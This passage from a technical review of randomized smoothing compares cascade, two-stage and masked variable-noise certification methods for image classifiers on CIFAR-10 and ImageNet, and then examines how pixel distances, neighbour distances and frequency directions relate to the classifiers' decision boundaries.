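Suppose the cascade stops at σ_k with class A. An attacker can change the answer by taking away A's majority at σ_k, or by giving a rival class a majority at one of the larger noise scales, which come earlier in the cascade. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A) and the smallest value of

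σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − p_j,B)

over all larger noise scales σ_j and rival classes B, where p_j,B is B's share of the votes at σ_j.

This certificate does not require σ to be constant in the ball. If an altered image gives class A a majority at a larger σ, the cascade stops earlier but still returns A. The certificate is consistent with the dimension limit because the program has measured the vote at every larger σ, so it never has to infer the vote at one σ from the vote at another.

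The cascade can miss the largest radius because it takes the largest σ with a majority. The invented ship has 70% of the votes at σ = 1, so the cascade stops there and certifies a radius of 0.48, while the two-stage system certifies 1.03.

A wrong majority at a large σ also ends the cascade before a smaller σ can correct it. On CIFAR-10 with σ fixed at 1, Jeong and Shin found no majority for 43.8% of test images and a wrong majority for 7.6%. The cascade reduced the share with no majority to 5.0% but raised the share with a wrong majority to 14.5%. To reduce wrong majorities, they fine-tuned the diffusion model so that its outputs vary more between classes when it fails to recover the original image.

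In an appendix they consider picking the σ with the largest radius instead, as the per-image searches tried to do. For a short list this has a valid certificate:

R = ½ (largest radius − largest value of σΦ⁻¹(p_B) over all noise scales and rival classes).

Here the Lipschitz property helps by putting the votes at different noise scales into the same unit. For each unit of distance, the attacker can lower the winner's value by at most 1 and raise a rival's by at most 1, so the radius is half the gap between them. For the ship, the radius would be about 0.94 if no rival got more than 2,000 votes at σ = 1. This is better than the simple guarantee for a list search, which could never exceed the radius at the smallest σ. But the program must sample at every noise scale for every image, whereas the cascade often stops early and on average took only about 1.5 times as long as fixed noise.

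### Results compared with fixed noise

The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, that Sun and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The methods in the first five rows use the same pretrained denoiser and classifier without fine-tuning.

| Method | R = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
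| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Two-stage, σ from 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Two-stage, σ from 0.25, 0.5 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 35.6 | 25.9 | 18.4 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Two-stage, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 17.8 | 12.5 | 6.7 |

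Sun and colleagues emphasise the last two rows. Their two-stage system certified 15.6% more images than the cascade at radius 0.5, 20.0% more at 0.75 and 15.7% more at 1.0. These relative gains equal 6.1, 5.7 and 3.4 percentage points. The cascade was six points better at radius 0. On ImageNet, the two-stage system's relative gains were 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. The cascade was ahead by one point at radius 0 and by eight at radius 2.0, where it certified 25.2% of images and the two-stage system certified 17.0%.

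The two-stage system took 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for fixed noise. The cascade took 20.2 seconds on average.

The two-stage system compares less favourably with fixed noise. A single classifier with σ = 0.5 and no fine-tuning beat the fine-tuned two-stage system at every listed radius up to 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1.5 on ImageNet. Jeong and Shin warn against comparing a method with the best fixed σ at each radius, because no single classifier achieves all those numbers, but this comparison uses the same σ throughout. On CIFAR-10, the two-stage system can certify a small share of images beyond radius 1.6, which σ = 0.5 cannot, including 6.7% at radius 2.0. However, its certified accuracy is three to five points lower than that of σ = 0.5 at most of the smaller radii.

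With identical networks and all three noise scales, the two-stage system had lower certified accuracy than σ = 0.5 alone at every radius up to 1.5, and lower than σ = 1 alone from radius 1.25 onwards. A large R_c doesn't help when the estimator picks the wrong σ or R_σ is small. Adding a fourth noise scale, 0.75, lowered certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues suspect that having more scales makes the choice of σ harder to predict and to certify.

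The shorter list of σ values, 0.25 and 0.5, did better. It classified 4.9 percentage points more images correctly than σ = 0.5 did on the same networks, but its certified accuracy was one to three points lower at radii from 0.5 to 1.25.

The cascade gives stronger evidence that varying σ can help. In Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 experiments, fixed noise at σ = 0.5 with their fine-tuned denoiser gave an accuracy of 75.1% at radius 0, 53.3% at 0.5, 32.5% at 1.0 and 15.3% at 1.5. A cascade from 0.5 to 0.25 with the same denoiser raised accuracy at radius 0 to 85.1% and changed it by at most 0.4 points at the larger radii (53.3%, 32.9% and 14.9%). On ImageNet, the same pair of noise scales raised accuracy from 65.8% to 75.0% without fine-tuning, and changed the results at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 by less than one point.

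Some of this gain may come from how fixed noise handles abstentions. The cascade tries again on images without a majority, but fixed noise could also classify some of them if the program estimated the runner-up's share separately, as Súkeník and colleagues suggested. Jeong and Shin did not test that alternative.

Their results for the cascade with all three noise scales are also higher than those Sun and colleagues report for it. Their cascade certified 25.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, slightly more than the two-stage system, and 16.2% at radius 1.5, clearly more than the two-stage system. The two papers used different set-ups, so it is uncertain which method certifies more images at large radii.

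### Routing images to different networks

The proof for locally constant noise still holds if the classifier changes along with σ. The estimator can therefore send each image to a network trained for one noise scale. Sun and colleagues tried this with one network for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1, and replacing both with stronger networks improved the combined system. Within each region, the system can't do better than the network used there.

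Certified routing predates this system. In *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022), a smoothed selector chooses between a smoothed classifier and an ordinary, more accurate network that has no certificate. When it picks the smoothed classifier, the certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the classifier's, and each stage gets half the permitted error probability. The proof uses the theorem of Cohen and colleagues directly, without a Lipschitz argument, which is further evidence that the newer proof method is not essential.

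Their selector measures how evenly the smoothed classifier's base network spreads its probabilities over the classes, and sends uncertain cases to the ordinary network. On 500 ImageNet images, the smoothed classifier alone had an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 42.2% at radius 1.0. With a strict threshold for using the smoothed classifier, accuracy rose to 80.0% and certified accuracy fell to 28.2%. Users can adjust this trade-off after training by changing the threshold.

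When an image is near the selector's decision boundary and the vote is too close to decide, Horváth and colleagues' system still returns a class if both networks agree on one, but with a certified radius of zero. A similar rule could help the two-stage system avoid some abstentions between regions, if the classifier gave the same class at every σ not yet ruled out.

### A mask under a fixed noise budget

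Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, adapt the classifier's input and keep the total noise budget fixed. Their system first adds noise of scale σ₁ to the image. A network uses this noisy copy to predict a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the original image by the mask, adds fresh noise and classifies a weighted average of the two noisy versions.

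The proof comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output reveals about its input. Each noisy version reveals a little about whether the image is the original or an altered one, and the theory adds up these amounts even when the second step depends on the outcome of the first. Two steps with noise scales σ₁ and σ₂ have the same certified radius as one step with a noise scale σ given by

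1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The budget already covers the first noisy copy of the image, so the mask can depend on that copy in any way, but it must not depend on the image otherwise.

The mask helps against an attacker who can change every pixel value by up to a small amount. This attacker has less influence on a masked image, so the second step needs less noise for the same guarantee. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and blacks out the rest, half the noise is enough. The mask does not help when the limit is on pixel distance, because the attacker can then concentrate the whole permitted change in the pixels that the mask keeps. The method therefore cannot replace varying σ in the certificates discussed so far.

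The system built by Lyu and colleagues worked well in its own setting when much of the image was irrelevant. They tested this by placing CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. With backgrounds of 96 by 96 pixels and σ = 1, the system classified 56.3% of images correctly, compared with 41.3% for the best alternative. On unmodified ImageNet images, it improved certified accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Certifying an ordinary CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12. Lyu and colleagues suggest that privacy odometers, which keep a running total of how much information each step reveals, could allow the noise scale to adapt freely.

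Lyu and colleagues also ran the neighbour-distance rule on the images with backgrounds, using the original code. At σ = 0.5, its accuracy fell from 59.1% on plain CIFAR-10 images to 10.8% with the largest backgrounds, while accuracy with fixed noise fell only from 63.6% to 56.6%. They do not explain the difference. Larger images lie farther apart, so the rule would add more noise to all of them unless someone adjusted its settings. Background also fills eight ninths of each image, so the distance between two images depends mostly on how their backgrounds differ.

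## Whether pixel distances track the decision boundary or image content

The neighbour-distance rule assumes that an image far from its neighbours is also far from the decision boundary. The rule beat constant noise on cone-shaped artificial data, where the assumption holds by design, but not on photographs. Súkeník and colleagues suggest, as "one possible reason" for the result on photographs, that Euclidean distances between images may not match differences in what the images show, so σ(x) would not follow the distance to the boundary. Neither the paper nor its appendices test this explanation. The experiments compare accuracies and certified radii but do not measure how far an image lies from the boundary.

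Pixel distance is probably a poor guide to image content, but it is less clear that this explains the weak results. A trained network's decision boundary doesn't follow content closely either, and the proof allows the noise to change so slowly across inputs that even a rule based on the exact distance to the boundary could hardly have varied it.

### Four distances

Arguments about the rule can easily mix up four quantities:

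- The neighbour distance depends only on the images.
- The distance to the nearest image of another class depends on the images and their labels.
- The boundary distance of the base classifier depends on the trained network.
- The boundary distance of the smoothed classifier depends on the network and on σ.

The pixel distance between an image and the nearest image of another class only loosely bounds the first image's distance to the base classifier's decision boundary. If the classifier labels both images correctly, the straight line between them must cross the boundary. The boundary is therefore closer to the first image than the second image is, but it can be closer by any factor.

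The boundary distances of the base and smoothed classifiers can differ just as much. Suppose the base classifier returns class A everywhere except in a flat sheet 0.01 thick, and an image lies 0.1 from that sheet, so its distance to the base classifier's boundary is 0.1. With σ = 0.25, only about 1.5% of the image's noisy copies fall in the sheet, which gives a certified radius of about 0.54. The smoothed classifier returns A everywhere, because no more than 1.6% of any image's noisy copies fall in the sheet.

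The smoothed classifier can also change the label of an image that is far from the base classifier's boundary. If the base classifier assigns a class only inside a ball of radius 10 in the space of CIFAR-10 images, the image at the centre is at distance 10 from the boundary. But noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14, so almost every noisy copy lands outside the ball and the smoothed classifier returns another class.

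The choice of σ should depend on the smoothed classifier, because the certificate is about its answer. Most published measurements are of base classifiers.

### Why isolated images might lie far from the boundary

The rule rests on the intuition that the boundary follows dense clusters of training images and is unlikely to pass near isolated ones. Súkeník and colleagues make an exception for a network that has overfitted to an isolated image, because it may have learned the image as a small island inside another class's region, with the boundary all around it.

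For the link between the geometry of the data and the decision boundary, they cite *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* by Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), who studied why some images are harder to classify than others. Baldock and colleagues examined how early in a network's layers the prediction for an image settles. At each layer, they classified the image by its nearest neighbours, comparing the layer's outputs rather than pixels. Images whose predictions settled early were, on average, farther from the decision boundary.

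This supports a link between easy images and large boundary distances, but it doesn't show that isolated images are easy. The method uses the classes of an image's neighbours, whereas the neighbour-distance rule uses only their distances from the image.

One can also argue for the opposite assumption. Methods that learn from partly labelled data often assume that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few examples. If so, images near the boundary would be isolated too.

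A one-dimensional example shows how both can be true at once. The examples of one class follow a normal distribution centred at −2, and those of the other follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The best boundary is at 0, where examples are 3.7 times as sparse as at the centre of either class, so their neighbours are about 3.7 times as far away. Examples are just as sparse at 3.6, on the outer side of the second class. The neighbour-distance rule would give both points the same σ, although one lies on the boundary and the other is 3.6 units from it.

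This problem does not arise with the cone-shaped data, because both classes are densest near the tip, where they meet. Whether photographs resemble the cone or the two separate clusters depends on the data and the network, and the question would remain even with a perfect measure of content.

### Why attacks give only upper bounds

Researchers usually estimate a boundary distance by attacking the network. If an attack finds an altered image at distance t that the network classifies differently, the boundary lies within t, so t is an upper bound on the distance. If the attack finds nothing, a better one might still succeed. A certified radius gives a lower bound, but on the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary.

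The bound can be loose. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10, then searched for the closest point to an image where the two classes had equal scores. For one image, they found such a point at distance 0.178. A common attack, which looks for the point within distance 0.5 that the network classifies most strongly as a plane, crossed the boundary well before it ended at 0.494.

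Another image was 2.14 from the closest boundary point found, about twelve times the first image's distance. An attack limited to distance 0.5 would fail on this image.

Their own search is not guaranteed to find the closest point either, since the problem can have several local minima. They tried several optimisation programs, which almost always arrived at the same point. In fewer than 5% of cases, one type of program found a closer point.

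Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also tested a way to estimate the distance to the boundary without finding a boundary point, which divides the winning class's lead by how steeply that lead falls as the image changes. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. Following the direction of steepest fall until the class changed gave a better estimate, only 6% too large on average, although for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid images first.

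The network in this study had only two classes, took 200 wavelet coefficients (numbers that describe coarse and fine patterns in the image) as input, and was 84% accurate. The distances measured on it therefore do not apply to ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Distances are still likely to vary widely between images in those networks, and varying the noise scale is useful only if they do.

### How far images lie from the boundary

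A later study used ordinary image networks, which take pixels as their input and distinguish all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that two networks both classified correctly. The networks had the same architecture, but one had ordinary training and the other adversarial training with alterations of up to 0.5 in pixel distance. For each image they searched for the shortest alteration that changed the class. The table shows how many of the 100 images had no boundary point that the search could find within a given distance. (The published percentages are these counts multiplied by each network's test accuracy.)

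| Distance | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 95 | 88 | 72 | 40 | 3 |

With ordinary training, half the images lie within roughly 0.1 of the decision boundary and nearly all within 0.25. With adversarial training, the middle of the range of distances to the boundary is between 0.5 and 1. The average distance between an image and its neighbours on CIFAR-10 is about 10, so an image is typically many times farther from its neighbours than from the boundary.

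The neighbour distances are the same for both networks because the images are the same, so no rule that uses only the images can predict how large the boundary distance is. At best, such a rule could predict which images are farther from the boundary than others. Paiton and colleagues found that training method affected boundary distances much more than architecture or accuracy did.

They repeated the experiment with 500 MNIST images. After ordinary training, 1.8% of the images were more than distance 2 from the decision boundary, and none were more than 4 from it. After adversarial training, these shares were 70% and 0.6%. MNIST digits are much farther from the boundary than CIFAR-10 photographs, but closer to their neighbours. The settings that Súkeník and colleagues used imply an average neighbour distance of about 5 on MNIST, half the CIFAR-10 value. Between these two collections, the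 relation is the opposite of what the rule assumes. This doesn't refute the rule, which compares images within one collection, but it shows that much besides neighbour distance affects the distance to the boundary.

The decision boundary also moves during training, while the images stay fixed. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked this movement by using the DeepFool attack to measure the distance from images to the boundary. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. After each round of training, they averaged the distances over 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

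On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the average distance from the images to the decision boundary jumped after the first round of training and then declined over the remaining 39, even when the error rate had almost stopped improving. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary. With adversarial training the decline was much weaker, and on MNIST the final average distance was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. Mickisch and colleagues report the same pattern for CIFAR-10 but published graphs only for the two simpler datasets.

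Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. The proposed explanation is that training penalises mistakes and so moves the boundary towards misclassified images. If isolated images are misclassified more often, the boundary would move towards them too, which is a second reason to doubt that they are far from it.

The boundary doesn't have to be this close. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared the distance between classes with the size of the usual attacks, measuring both by the largest change to any single pixel value. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. A classifier could therefore keep its boundary outside the reach of such attacks around every training image. Real networks do not, so we can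 use the distance to the nearest image of another class to judge how far away the boundary could be, but not how far away it is.

Randomized smoothing normally uses a network trained on noisy images, but none of these experiments did, and none measured the boundary of a smoothed classifier. They show that neighbour distance and boundary distance differ in size and cause, but not whether the two are correlated across images.

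### What a perfect estimate could achieve

Suppose a rule set σ using only each image's exact boundary distance b. The certificate for slowly changing noise requires the logarithm of σ to change by at most r per unit of pixel distance. The straight path from an image to its nearest boundary point has length b, so the logarithm of σ can change by at most rb along it, and the image's σ can be at most e^(rb) times the σ at the boundary.

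In the experiments on photographs, r was usually 0.01. For an image at distance 2 from the boundary, σ can then grow by a factor of at most 1.02, for example from 0.25 at the boundary to 0.255 at the image. Of the 100 images that Paiton and colleagues measured, only three might lie farther than 2 from the boundary, even with the adversarially trained network. The smoothed classifier's boundary may be more distant, but at distance 4 the factor is still only 1.04. To raise σ from 0.12 to 0.5, an image would have to be 143 units from the boundary, more than twice the longest diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube.

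The neighbour-distance rule varied σ more than this because neighbour distances cover a wider range than boundary distances. It raised σ by about 5% for an average image. Much of that variation cannot have followed the boundary distance, but using a perfect estimate of the boundary distance instead would have made σ almost constant.

So the mismatch that Súkeník and colleagues suspected may well exist without being the main reason their rule did no better than constant noise. At r = 0.01, a good rule and a bad one should give nearly the same results. The mismatch matters more when σ can jump between regions or when σ(x) helps to train the network, because the limit on r does not apply in those cases.

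### Pixel distance and what an image shows

A small example shows why pixel distance is a poor guide to content. Take a greyscale image of 8 by 8 pixels that shows a light vertical line on a dark background. Each of its eight rows reads

0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2.

If the line moves one pixel to the right, each row reads

0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2.

Two values in each row have changed by 0.6, 16 values in all, so the distance is √(16 × 0.36) = 2.4. The table compares this distance with those for other changes.

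| Change to the image | Values changed | Size of each change | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the line by one pixel | 16 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Move the line by three pixels | 16 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Erase the line | 8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Raise or lower every value by 0.2 at random | 64 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The random change covers the whole picture with visible speckles, yet it is smaller in pixel distance than the shift. Erasing the line is also a smaller change than moving it, so a nearest-neighbour search would rank an empty background above the same line one pixel away. Once the line has moved clear of its old position, moving it farther adds nothing to the distance.

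Adjacent pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so shifting a photograph produces a smaller pixel distance than shifting a thin line. But the distance is still large because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the root-mean-square difference between adjacent values is 0.08, a one-pixel shift has a length of 0.08 × √3,072, or about 4.4. That is nearly half the average neighbour distance and far more than the distance to the decision boundary of either network in the table of CIFAR-10 measurements.

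Contrast has a similar effect. Suppose two unrelated photographs each lie at distance 10 from the average image, in directions at right angles to each other. They are √200, or 14.1, apart. Halving the contrast of one photograph moves it to distance 5 from the average, and the two are then √125, or 11.2, apart. The faded photograph still shows the same thing, but the neighbour-distance rule would give it about 3% less noise at r = 0.01 because it is now closer to the other images.

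Pixel distance also ignores how pixels are arranged. Applying the same random shuffle to the pixel positions of every CIFAR-10 image would make the pictures unrecognisable to a person but leave the distance between any two unchanged, so the rule would give each image the same σ as before. The shuffle would strongly affect a convolutional network, which detects patterns in small groups of adjacent pixels, because it scatters those groups. Distances between neighbouring images therefore contain no information about whether a convolutional network can easily detect a pattern. This is the strongest argument for Súkeník and colleagues' proposal to look for a distance that suits both images and convolutional networks.

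Some methods that depend on distances between images already take them from elsewhere. Gong, Lim and Inouye (2025), in *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization*, train a network to turn images into shorter lists of numbers while keeping the distances between them roughly intact. Their training penalty is the average of

(d_X(x, x′) − d_Z(z, z′))²,

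where x and x′ are two images, z and z′ are their shorter descriptions, and d_X and d_Z are the distances in the two spaces. The method can take d_X from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, so that the distances reflect what the images show. Gong and colleagues report that keeping distances intact improved their results further when such a space was available. This is evidence that content distances are useful for some tasks. It says nothing about decision boundaries.

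A distance that matched image content perfectly might still fail to predict the decision boundary of an ordinary network, because such a network changes its classification after alterations of about 0.1, which a person cannot see and which leave the content unchanged. When Paiton and colleagues looked for further boundary points, each at a right angle to the previous ones, the alterations became visible only after more than 50 directions, compared with about 20 for the adversarially trained network. The alterations for the adversarially trained network also made more sense to a person; for example, some ships that it classified as cars had gained wheel-like shapes.

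However, Paiton and colleagues interpret one of their results as a sign that adversarial training weakened the link between nearness and meaning. They counted which other classes lay across the decision boundary near each image. With adversarial training, these classes became more varied and more evenly represented for eight of the ten original classes. If nearness followed meaning, one might expect a few similar classes to dominate, such as dogs around cats. The effect was less clear in a larger network, with an increase for six of the ten classes.

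### Small changes that alter the true class

Pixel distance can also be small when the content changes a great deal. On MNIST, adding a bar of eight white pixels to the black background in the right place can turn a 1 into a 7, and the new image is only √8, or 2.8, away from the original. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves the same image a distance of 7 and leaves the digit readable.

Paiton and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images and found no consistent length of change at which an image becomes ambiguous to a person, because the direction of the change matters as much as its length. Someone could mistake one of their ships for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, while a horse is still clearly a horse after a change of 1.2.

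In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual adversarial attack by changing an image's true class while keeping the network's answer the same. They altered MNIST digits within limits that some networks provably tolerate, and human labellers then assigned many of the altered digits to a different class. The certificates were correct because the networks' answers had not changed, but for these digits the answers were now wrong. The experiments limited the largest change to any pixel value and the number of changed pixels, so the results do not translate directly into certified radii in pixel distance. They do show that a larger certified region is better only if the true class stays the same throughout it.

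No norm can solve this problem completely. A norm is a rule for measuring the length of a change (pixel distance uses the Euclidean norm), and it gives a change the same length whatever image the change is applied to. For example, the same change might harmlessly darken a small patch of sky in one photograph but black out the red lamp of a traffic light in another. Any limit on length that excludes the harmful change also excludes the harmless one, so separating them requires a distance that takes the image itself into account.

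But randomized smoothing does not need such a perfect separation. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 is useful if every change shorter than 0.5 leaves the true class intact. It can leave out longer harmless changes, such as shifting the picture by one pixel, without being less useful. So pixel distance can be a sound way to define a small attack even if it is a poor measure of similarity.

The neighbour-distance rule relies on pixel distance more heavily than certification does, because it compares photographs of different things at distances of around 10, where harmless and harmful changes are thoroughly mixed. An objection to this use of pixel distance therefore doesn't apply to certifying radii in it. A rule could choose σ using another distance and still report its certified radius in pixel distance, provided that σ changed slowly enough in pixel distance or stayed constant inside the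 ball.

### A direct test of the conjecture

Súkeník and colleagues report no correlation between an image's neighbour distance and its boundary distance or best noise scale. Measuring one would not take much computation:

1. Take 500 CIFAR-10 test images and compute the neighbour distance of each, with the same k = 20 as in the original rule.
2. Certify every image at eight fixed noise scales between 0.125 and 1.0, and record the σ that gives the largest radius for the correct class.
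3. Attack the smoothed classifier at one fixed σ to get an upper bound on its boundary distance. The certified radius at that σ is the lower bound.
4. Rank the images by neighbour distance, by best σ and by boundary distance, and calculate how well the rankings agree.

Step 2 would take about 17 hours at the 15 seconds per certificate that Cohen and colleagues needed in 2019. Using 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000 would reduce this to less than two hours. With 500 images, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.045, so a correlation of 0.1 would be barely distinguishable from chance. Sun and colleagues have already certified CIFAR-10 training images at several noise scales to train their estimator, so only the neighbour distances would be missing for those images.

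Class and contrast could both produce a misleading correlation. Jeong and Shin found that ships tolerate more noise than most classes, and ships might also have distant neighbours because of their backgrounds, so the rankings should also be compared within each class. A high-contrast image tends to have distant neighbours and may also tolerate more noise because its shapes stand out more. Adjusting all images to the same contrast before computing the neighbour distances would show how much of the correlation remains.

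The test should also include a second neighbour distance that reflects content, such as one computed from CLIP embeddings of the images. If the content distance predicted the best σ and pixel distance did not, the conjecture of Súkeník and colleagues would be right about the images. If neither predicted it, the assumption that isolated images lie far from the boundary would more likely be at fault, and a better distance would not fix the rule.

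## Directions in which convolutional networks are sensitive

Súkeník and colleagues hoped for a distance that suits convolutional networks as well as images. Under such a distance, steps of equal length would bring an image equally close to the decision boundary in every direction. Pixel distance treats all directions the same, but a trained network may switch class after a very short step in one direction and only after a very long one in another.

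Suppose the boundary is 1 unit away in one direction and 10 units away in a perpendicular direction. If we divide all lengths in the second direction by 10, both boundary points are at distance 1, and a change of 5 in the second direction counts the same as a change of 0.5 in the first. This makes the distances equal only in the two directions we chose. If the boundary is a straight line through the two points, its nearest point is now 0.71 away, in a direction between the two, and moving parallel to the line never reaches it. A better distance can therefore remove the largest differences between directions, but not all of them.

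### Boundary distance by frequency

Most measurements of sensitivity sort directions by spatial frequency. Any image is a weighted sum of wave patterns, and the discrete cosine transform computes the weights. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, like gradual shading, and the highest-frequency ones alternate from one pixel to the next. The transform is a rotation of the image space, so it preserves pixel distance. Changing any one weight by 0.5 therefore moves the image by 0.5, whatever the frequency.

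Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the boundary distance separately for different frequencies. For an image x, a classifier F and a set of directions S, they define the margin as

the smallest ‖δ‖ for which δ lies in S and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x).

If S contains every direction, the distance to the decision boundary within S is the ordinary boundary distance. The estimates come from a version of the DeepFool attack that can move the image only within S. They are upper bounds because the attack may not find the nearest boundary point in S.

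The first test of the method used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where the classes differ along one direction and the other 99 contain only noise. The table gives the median distances for a network with ten hidden layers and for a linear classifier.

| Directions searched | Network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The one that separates the classes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All 99 others together | 12.4 | 38.3 |
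| Three chosen at random from those 99 | 102 | 193 |
| Three chosen at random from the whole space | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The boundary is close in the direction that distinguishes the classes and far in the rest. The distances in those other directions are still finite, even for the linear classifier, because a finite training set always contains some accidental patterns in the noise. The last row shows that random directions hide the contrast, because they all overlap a little with the informative one. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) reports the same for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the distances in randomly chosen sets of directions were all about equal.

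For photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues moved a small window along the diagonal of the frequency grid, from the lowest frequencies to the highest. On CIFAR-10, the window covered 8 by 8 of the 32 by 32 frequencies, a sixteenth of the grid. If the decision boundary were flat and depended equally on all frequencies, restricting the change to the window would multiply the distance to the boundary by √16, or 4, wherever the window was.

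On MNIST and ImageNet, the distance to the decision boundary was short in low-frequency directions and much longer in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10 it was fairly even across all frequencies, so those networks also relied on fine detail that people hardly notice. The pattern varied little between architectures trained on the same images.

### Changing where the class information lies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the images or the networks caused this pattern. They reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, which turned coarse shapes into fine texture and vice versa, and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short and long distances largely swapped, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.2% for one CIFAR-10 network and from 76.2% to 68.1% on ImageNet, where the network trained on reversed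 images had a shorter training run.

This reversal, like shuffling the pixels, does not change any pixel distances. The neighbour-distance rule would therefore set the same noise, even though the boundary is now close in different directions.

In a second experiment, the group removed information instead of moving it. They kept only the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies of each CIFAR-10 training image and trained a network on these blurred copies. Within the highest-frequency window, 95% of test images were more than 5.05 from this network's boundary. The network still classified 89.7% of the original, unblurred images correctly, but a network with ordinary training scored only 27.5% on blurred images. Its boundary was close to the images in the high frequencies, so blurring was enough to move images across it.

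These boundaries can also disappear and return. Modas describes a network trained on both blurred images and images with only the high frequencies left, which classified 57.3% of the high-frequency images correctly. After 30 more rounds of training on blurred images alone, its accuracy on them fell to 10.0%, no better than chance, and the boundary had receded in the high-frequency directions. Another 30 rounds on both kinds of image brought the accuracy back to 59.1%.

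Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only in directions where they find information that separates the classes. But a network may not use all of this information. A network trained normally on MNIST relies mostly on low frequencies, yet one trained on digits with the lowest frequencies removed classified such digits with 98.7% accuracy. The images alone therefore do not explain which information a network uses.

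Adversarial training, which uses altered images, also changes the boundary. It increased distances to the boundary at all frequencies, most of all at high ones. This is surprising because the training alterations on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely low-frequency. The group compares this result with an artificial example in which either a small gap in one direction or a complicated alternating pattern in another can separate the classes. As they widened the gap, the network switched quite suddenly from using the pattern to using the gap, and the boundary in the pattern's direction disappeared.

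In one test, just 100 CIFAR-10 training images were replaced with adversarial examples, and an existing network was trained a little further. Its accuracy stayed at 90%, but its decision boundary in the direction of the original attack moved much farther away from those 100 images than from 1,000 unaltered ones.

Rather than choosing directions by frequency, Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary along successive directions at right angles to one another. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the tenth direction reached the boundary within a distance of 0.25 for 89 of 100 images, nearly as many as the first. After adversarial training, the tenth reached it within 1.0 for only 19 images, compared with 60 for the first. If the boundary with each of the nine rival classes were flat, there would be only about nine such directions, so the boundary must bend. A distance that only rescales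 fixed directions cannot fully capture such a boundary.

### The architecture's own bias

The same group separated the effect of the architecture from that of the images in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020). They made artificial greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with the formula

x = εyv + w.

Here y is the class, +1 or −1, v is a wave pattern of length 1, and w is Gaussian noise in every other direction. With ε = 1 and a noise scale of 3, the two classes were 2 units apart in every dataset, and the noise had a typical length of 96. Only the frequency of v differed between datasets.

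A classifier that uses only v makes no mistakes, and simple logistic regression did well. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 fitted nearly all of the 10,000 training images for every v, but they classified new images well only for certain frequencies and had memorised the noise for the others. Removing the pooling layers made the results much more even across frequencies.

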